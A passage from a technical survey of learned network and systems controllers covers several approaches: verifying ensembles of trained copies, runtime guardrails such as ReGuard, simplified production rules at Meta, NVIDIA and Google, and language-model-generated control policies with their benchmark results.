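The gradient search did much worse on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley. The distance for these tasks counts only inputs on which both networks push in the same direction, and the search often failed to satisfy that condition. The evidence that verification is necessary comes mainly from these tasks, since the repeated search came close to matching verification on Aurora.

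*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, also tried random sampling. The researchers ran each pair of copies on 1,000 random inputs and used the largest difference they saw. This left poor copies in some of the selections for Aurora and for the car. But 1,000 samples is very few for a network that takes 30 input values, and networks of this size run very quickly. Several million samples would have been a fairer comparison with queries that can take hours.

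### When the copies agree and are all wrong

In the three-copy example, A and B might share a mistake that C does not make. The selection would then discard the only good copy. The engine can prove that two copies always act alike within a range, but that does not show that they act well. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee that the selected networks are correct. They also acknowledge that it assumes there is one right solution, so it may discard a good copy that solves the problem differently.

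They reply that different copies tend to make different mistakes. Most copies were poor in the first Aurora batch and in the pole-balancing test, where 11 of 16 failed. In both cases the selection removed all the poor copies, presumably because they disagreed with one another as well as with the good ones.

The researchers tested this further on the car task, where 12 of the 16 copies were good. They made smaller pools by keeping all four poor copies and only some of the good ones, then ran the selection on every possible pool. The table gives the results for a rule that discards every copy whose score is above the largest gap between scores.

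| Good copies | Poor copies | Chance of picking a good one at random | Chance after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 67% | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 63% |

The selection helped in every case, but it was much less reliable when fewer of the copies were good. With two good copies and four poor ones, at least one poor copy remained after selection in 35 of the 66 pools.

The size of the disagreement alone is also a poor guide to the copies' quality. Among the discarded Aurora copies in the first batch, pairwise disagreement averaged 20.67 for good pairs and 26.22 for poor ones. In the second batch, the averages were 9.32 and 25.3. With Aurora's original scaling, a difference of 20 could mean that one copy raises its rate by 25% while the other cuts it by 20%, so even good copies can act very differently in some states. This fits what Rotman and colleagues found with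 Pensieve, and may explain why disagreement worked better for ranking copies within a batch than for triggering a switch at a fixed threshold.

None of these tests covers mistakes caused by the training itself. All the copies learn from the same simulator and reward, so they can all pick up the same faults. For example, copies of Aurora trained in the original simulator would all be unprepared for the processing noise on 1 ms links, and they might well agree there. An engineer would need a different kind of check to catch such a fault, such as a whiRL query on the surviving copies or a test on real equipment.

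### Guardrails in operating systems and networks

Some newer monitors check the controller's inputs, its outputs or the state of the system directly, so they do not need extra trained copies. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general format for such checks inside an operating system. A developer writes a property, says when to check it, and chooses what should happen if it fails. The property might be that inputs resemble the training data, that small input changes do not cause large output changes, or that no task waits too long. If the check fails, the system can log the failure, switch to an older policy, retrain the network, lower the priority of some tasks, or stop them.

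One example guardrail monitors LinnOS, a neural network that predicts whether a storage request will be slow, so that the system can send it to another copy of the data. A wrong prediction can leave a request waiting at a slow disk. Once a second, the guardrail checks how often this happens and turns the network off if the rate exceeds 5%. In a test, average delay fell after the network was turned off. The guardrail can act only after errors have slowed some requests, and it has no rule for turning the network back on.

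Saxena and colleagues do not report how much the checks slow the system down, though developers can limit the slowdown by checking less often. They also warn that several guardrails could interfere with one another. Correcting one violation might cause another, and the system could swing back and forth between them.

Switching a controller off completely also gives up its good decisions. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, present ReGuard, which changes only the decisions that look risky. It first searches for network conditions e with a high regret,

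R(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(controller, e),

where J is the expected total reward. The best reference is whichever of several hand-written methods does best under those conditions. If the link fails and every method does badly, the regret is low, so the search concentrates on losses that the controller could have avoided.

ReGuard then compares the controller's decisions with those of the better method to find states where the controller was too aggressive or too cautious. It turns these into short rules with thresholds on the measurements. When a rule matches, ReGuard adjusts the action by a limited amount in the safer direction, and otherwise it leaves the action unchanged.

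The researchers tested ReGuard on Pensieve, Sage, and a load balancer called Park. ReGuard found conditions in which these controllers performed 43% to 64% worse than the reference methods. In one example, with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the worst gaps, and performance on normal traces stayed the same or improved slightly. Retraining Sage on difficult conditions recovered only part of the loss and worsened its performance on normal ones.

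ReGuard's rules come from failures found by its search. They also helped under difficult conditions generated by other tools, so they are not limited to the exact traces in the search. But a new kind of failure might match no rule, and ReGuard would then leave the controller's action unchanged. A novelty monitor could still detect unfamiliar inputs, although it would not show whether the controller was handling them badly.

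Stricter protection can also lower ordinary performance. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) adds an auditor to learned video controllers on Starlink satellite connections. The auditor changes a requested bitrate only if the request breaks a safety rule. A stricter version also uses warning signs such as a low buffer. For a controller called SABR, switching from the basic auditor to the stricter one reduced the share of severely disrupted sessions from 12.33% to 11.01%, but the stricter one intervened more often and the overall quality score fell by about 0.9%. For Pensieve, which had no protection of its own, adding an auditor improved both measures, because avoiding long stalls raised the quality score more than the loss of picture quality lowered it.

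## Readable rules in production: Meta, NVIDIA and Google

ReGuard and similar monitors leave the neural network in place and step in when it seems likely to fail. Meta, NVIDIA and Google have instead put simpler rules into production. Meta and NVIDIA each trained a network and then deployed a simplified copy of it, while Google searched directly for a short program.

### Meta: a formula with three numbers

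*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes ABRL, a bitrate controller for web videos on Facebook, which Meta owns. Its inputs are a bandwidth forecast, the seconds of video in the buffer, and the size of the next segment at each available quality. The number of qualities varies from video to video, so the same small network scores each quality separately, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. The team trained the network in a simulator on more than 100,000 traces from real sessions.

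The researchers wanted to beat Facebook's existing rule on both picture quality and stalling, but did not know which reward would achieve this. So they trained controllers with many different reward weights, using an optimiser to choose which weights to try next. The optimiser searched for the highest quality among controllers whose stalling was at most 5% worse than the existing rule's.

When the researchers plotted the trained network's decisions, the boundaries between bitrates were almost straight lines. This suggested a simple replacement:

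target bitrate = a × forecast bandwidth + b × buffer + c.

To find a, b and c, they picked random pairs of forecast and buffer level and recorded the probabilities the network gave to a set of evenly spaced bitrates. The target for each pair was the average bitrate, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if 1, 2 and 3 Mbps had probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the target would be 2.1 Mbps. They chose the values of a, b and c that best fit the targets. During playback, the player uses these values to calculate a target and fetches the highest available bitrate below it.

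An engineer can check some properties of this rule by reading it. If a and b are positive, a forecast of higher throughput or a fuller buffer can never lower the chosen bitrate, as long as the available bitrates stay the same. diffRL needed six queries to check a weaker version of this property for Pensieve.

Mao and colleagues chose the formula so that engineers could understand, verify and maintain it. In simulation, its average stall rate was 0.8% higher than the network's and its picture quality was 0.6% lower. The loss was larger in the worst cases, with a stall rate 8.9% higher at the 95th percentile. The fitting method may be partly responsible, because it gives every random pair equal weight, whereas Metis gives more weight to states where a mistake would do more harm.

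For a week, the team compared the formula with Facebook's existing rule in a live trial of more than 30 million sessions.

| Connections | Change in average bitrate | Change in stalls |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.6% | −0.4% |
| Slower than 500 kbps | +5.9% | −2.4% |

Viewers also watched 0.2% more video. The gain in bitrate was larger than the noise on every day of the trial, but the overall change in stalls is less certain. Yan and colleagues cited this Facebook trial as finding no change in stalls beyond the noise. The trial did not include the neural network, so the performance lost by simplifying it is known only from simulation.

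The final rule has only three numbers, so the network may not have been necessary. Mao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a linear policy directly, but it did worse than existing hand-written rules. They suspect that this kind of training struggles to find a good simple policy even when one exists. But they acknowledge that once engineers know what form a simple policy should take, other tuning methods are currently more practical than reinforcement learning. They do not report tuning a, b and c directly, which would have shown whether the network found anything that a search using less computation would have missed.

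They expect reinforcement learning to help more when the controller has more inputs, such as the viewer's region or the type of video. A policy with more inputs would probably not reduce to a straight line, so Meta might have to choose between the extra performance and a rule its engineers can read.

### NVIDIA: decision trees for speed

NVIDIA had a more pressing reason to replace its neural network, which did not fit within the limits of its network cards. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2022) describes RL-CC, a learned controller with 2,753 weights, for cards that let one machine read and write another's memory directly. A round trip between such machines takes about 10 microseconds, and the team gave the controller about 2 microseconds to make each decision. The card's processor has no floating-point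 arithmetic, and the controller gets only a few hundred bytes of memory.

They first built smaller networks that used whole numbers and lookup tables, which cut the time per decision to 450 microseconds. These networks still included an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one decision to the next. Replacing it with a short history of past inputs cut the time to 17 microseconds. They could not shrink the network further without harming its performance.

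The team knew of Metis, but a single decision tree small enough for the card did not perform well. They instead used gradient boosting, which builds a series of small trees. The first tree imitates the network, each later tree learns to correct the remaining error, and the controller adds their outputs. If the network would multiply the sending rate by 1.10 and the first tree gives 1.06, the later trees should together add about 0.04. The final controller had at most ten trees, each at most four questions deep, and took 0.9 microseconds per decision.

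The trees are about 19 times faster than the 17-microsecond network they copied. Fuhrer and colleagues report a 500-fold speed-up because they compare the trees with the 450-microsecond network.

The next table shows how the three versions performed on real cards when several machines sent data to one receiver. Goodput is the useful data delivered, as a share of the link's capacity.

| Controller | Time per decision | Goodput, 16 connections | Goodput, 64 connections | Goodput, 128 connections |
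|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with LSTM | 450 µs | 91% | 33% | 40% |
| Network without LSTM | 17 µs | 91% | 31% | 39% |
| Boosted trees | 0.9 µs | 86% | 86% | 85% |

With 64 connections, both networks reacted too slowly and lost about 60,000 packets per connection, while the trees lost fewer than two. In a simulation that gave the trees and the simpler network the same 2-microsecond delay, their goodput was identical and their latencies differed by less than 2%. The trees therefore kept nearly all of the policy's quality, and the networks failed on the cards because they were slow. With 16 connections, the networks could keep up and delivered 5 percentage points more than the trees.

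Fuhrer and colleagues compared RL-CC with two hand-written controllers, DCQCN and Swift, on a test cluster of 64 machines. When many machines sent data to one receiver, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput than RL-CC but much higher latency. With the most connections in this test, DCQCN lost an average of 25.7 packets per connection, Swift 9.1 and RL-CC 2.8. When every machine sent data to every other, RL-CC had both higher goodput and lower latency than DCQCN. The comparison with Swift is weaker because the researchers had no official version and wrote their own. The cluster carried test traffic rather than customers' work.

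Ten trees whose outputs are added together are hard to read, and readability was not the reason for using trees. A tree with four levels of questions has up to 16 leaves, so ten trees have up to 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of leaves, although many of these can never occur.

The researchers fed the controller nine artificial combinations of past and present conditions and recorded how it changed the sending rate. They used these results, rather than the trees themselves, to explain the controller.

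| Previous condition | Link now underused | Link now on target | Link now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underused | × 1.05 | × 0.92 | × 0.89 |
| On target | × 1.10 | × 1.00 | × 0.90 |
| Congested | × 1.15 | × 1.07 | × 0.94 |

The controller cuts its rate more sharply when congestion has just begun than when it has lasted a while, unlike DCQCN, which reacts more strongly the longer congestion lasts. The controller also slows down by 8% when an underused link reaches its target, which the researchers interpret as anticipating that other senders are also speeding up. The table covers only nine of the possible inputs. It is easy to understand and could help someone design a better hand-written rule, but the same test would work just as well on a neural network.

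### Google: a seven-line scheduling rule

When a job arrives in a Google data centre, a scheduler called Borg chooses a machine for it. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if most of its processor capacity is free, so poor choices leave resources stranded.

Google DeepMind looked for a better rule with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an evaluator scores the result. The best programs become examples in later prompts. In the scheduling task described in the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the search started from the rule already in use, and the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads.

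The resulting function is seven lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, although it also weighs other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. The rule therefore favours machines where the job would use up processor capacity and memory at the same pace. The first two terms favour machines with more free room.

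Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 processors, 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The second machine scores worst, because the job would take half its memory and leave 18 processors idle. The emptiest machine scores best. A machine that the job would fill exactly scores −4, so the rule does not pack jobs as tightly as possible, which an engineer might want to question.

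Such a short formula also allows proofs with ordinary calculus. For any m, the score is highest when c = m/√(1 + m), which is slightly less than m, and this holds for every job and machine. An engineer can also see that the function would divide by zero if a job requested no memory, so another part of the system has to rule that out.

The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it can affect efficiency but cannot send a job to a machine that is unable to run it. Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for more than a year (Google DeepMind, 2025).

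*AlphaEvolve* reports that Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. It gives no figures for the reinforcement-learning alternative, so an outsider cannot tell how much better the code performed, or whether Google would have accepted a slower or less efficient rule in order to be able to read it. The task also suits a short formula because the rule needs only four numbers for each machine, whereas Decima has to account for how the stages of every job depend on one another.

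### Whether generated code is replacing neural controllers

Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to write control policies as code. They usually compare this code with hand-written rules, so there is little direct evidence on whether it does better than neural networks.

In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) present PolicySmith, which generates a new policy for each workload. They acknowledge that neural controllers can perform much better than fixed rules, but object that such controllers are opaque, slow to run and hard to deploy safely. Their main test was caching, where a policy decides which stored items to discard when space runs out. For each of eight recorded workloads, a small language model wrote 500 policies in 20 rounds, and each new prompt included the two best policies so far as examples.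 Using the language model cost about $7 in total for all eight searches. The best policy from each search matched or beat 14 existing methods on its own workload, but none of the 14 was a neural network.

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three AlphaEvolve-like tools on ten systems problems. For congestion control in data centres, the best generated algorithm cut queue length by 49% compared with a published human design, with similar throughput. The search took about an hour and cost at most $15. Results depended on the tool and the language model. One tool, paired with GPT-5, ended all three of its congestion control runs with the same score as the human design. None of the generated solutions for moving data cheaply between clouds improved on the published one.

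Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the AlphaEvolve system has become a core part of Google's infrastructure. It found better caching policies in two days, while earlier efforts had taken months, and its new rules for the Spanner database reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%. The report does not compare these rules with neural networks. Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve a neural network that plans the operation of electricity grids, so generated code can be used to improve a neural network as well as to replace one.

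The clearest comparison with neural controllers comes from *ReForge*, in which a language model writes rules for choosing among five existing bitrate controllers. Three of the controllers, including Pensieve, are neural networks, and two are hand-written. The researchers had the model write rules for the five datasets the networks had been trained on. They then added four new datasets one at a time, letting the model revise the rules after each. The table gives average scores in simulation.

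| Controller | Five training datasets | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.584 | 1.410 |
| Merina, another neural network | 1.572 | 1.454 |
| Model predictive control, cautious version | 1.368 | 1.664 |
| Generated rules, written once | 1.583 | 1.427 |
| Generated rules, after revision | 1.581 | 1.794 |

On networks like those in training, the generated rules mostly selected Pensieve and did no better than it. Their advantage on the new datasets came from switching to a hand-written method where the neural networks did badly. In a real browser player, the revised rules averaged 2.519, compared with 1.856 for Pensieve and 2.309 for the cautious version of model predictive control.

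The language model also contributed less than these figures might suggest. A search that changed the rules at random, without a language model, reached 1.771 under the same tests, although each round took 32 times as long.

ReForge still runs three neural networks, so these results do not show that generated code is displacing them. An engineer can read ReForge's rules to see which controller will act, but if the rules select Pensieve, its choice of bitrate is as opaque as before.

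### Whether code is easier to check

Cheng and colleagues write that they readily understood the generated solutions in all their case studies, which they attribute to the small size of the code. They are experts judging their own experiments, but the Google rule supports the claim. They also say that keeping code understandable will need more research once these tools change several parts of a system at once.

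Even a short program can be hard to follow. Dwivedula and colleagues print one of their caching policies, a program of about 20 lines that adds or subtracts points for an item's age, size and number of uses. It contains more than a dozen numerical constants, such as the 300 that divides the age and the 500 that divides the size. An engineer can see that old and large items lose points, but not why these values work or what changing one would do.

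The same policy may contain a mistake. The researchers describe one line as a penalty for old items, but it compares the time of an item's last use with a percentile of item ages. Elsewhere in the function, age means the time since the last use. If it means the same here, the line compares a clock time with a length of time and probably does not do what they describe. A careful reader can find such a problem in the code, but could not find it by looking at a neural network's weights. The search still kept the policy, including this line, because it scored well.

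The language model's descriptions are not reliable either. *ReForge* had three models write rules from the same measurements. Two of them wrote rules that the measurements did not support, or code that did not match their descriptions of it. An engineer who trusted those descriptions would have misunderstood the controller.

Longer programs are likely to make these problems worse, and length depends partly on which language model writes the program. *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) used several models to rewrite BBR, and o1-preview and Qwen 2.5 produced much longer code than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Even the 31-leaf bitrate tree got slightly worse after Jia and colleagues edited it by hand.

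PolicySmith also wrote congestion controllers for the Linux kernel, where a bug can crash the whole machine, so each program had to pass the kernel's own safety checker. Of 100 programs, 63 passed at the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the language model received the error messages. The checker does not test how well a program controls congestion. On a simple emulated link, the programs that passed used anywhere from 23% to 98% of the capacity.

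A search that tries hundreds of programs may find one that suits the evaluator's data and little else. Dwivedula and colleagues tested each caching policy on other workloads from the same collection. The best policy beat all 14 existing methods on 64% of them, but the worst did so on only 14%. They conclude that the policies do not overfit to a single workload. This conclusion is fair for the better policies, since beating all 14 methods at once is a demanding test, but given the gap between the best and the worst, a lot can depend on the workload used in the search.

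The first ReForge rules had the same weakness. They did well on the data the model had when it wrote them, but then scored below the cautious version of model predictive control on the new networks. Reading the rules would not have revealed this, because they were reasonable given that data.

ReForge therefore tests every revision before using it. A new set of rules must raise the average score across all the datasets so far by at least 0.01, and no dataset's score may fall more than 0.01 below its previous best. Of 40 proposed revisions, 12 passed. Four of the others failed because they lowered the score on an earlier dataset too much. The test can also reject useful changes. With eight datasets, a revision that helps only one must raise that dataset's score by at least 0.08, and several revisions for a 5G dataset failed for this reason. The model later combined the 5G change with two others,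 and that version passed.
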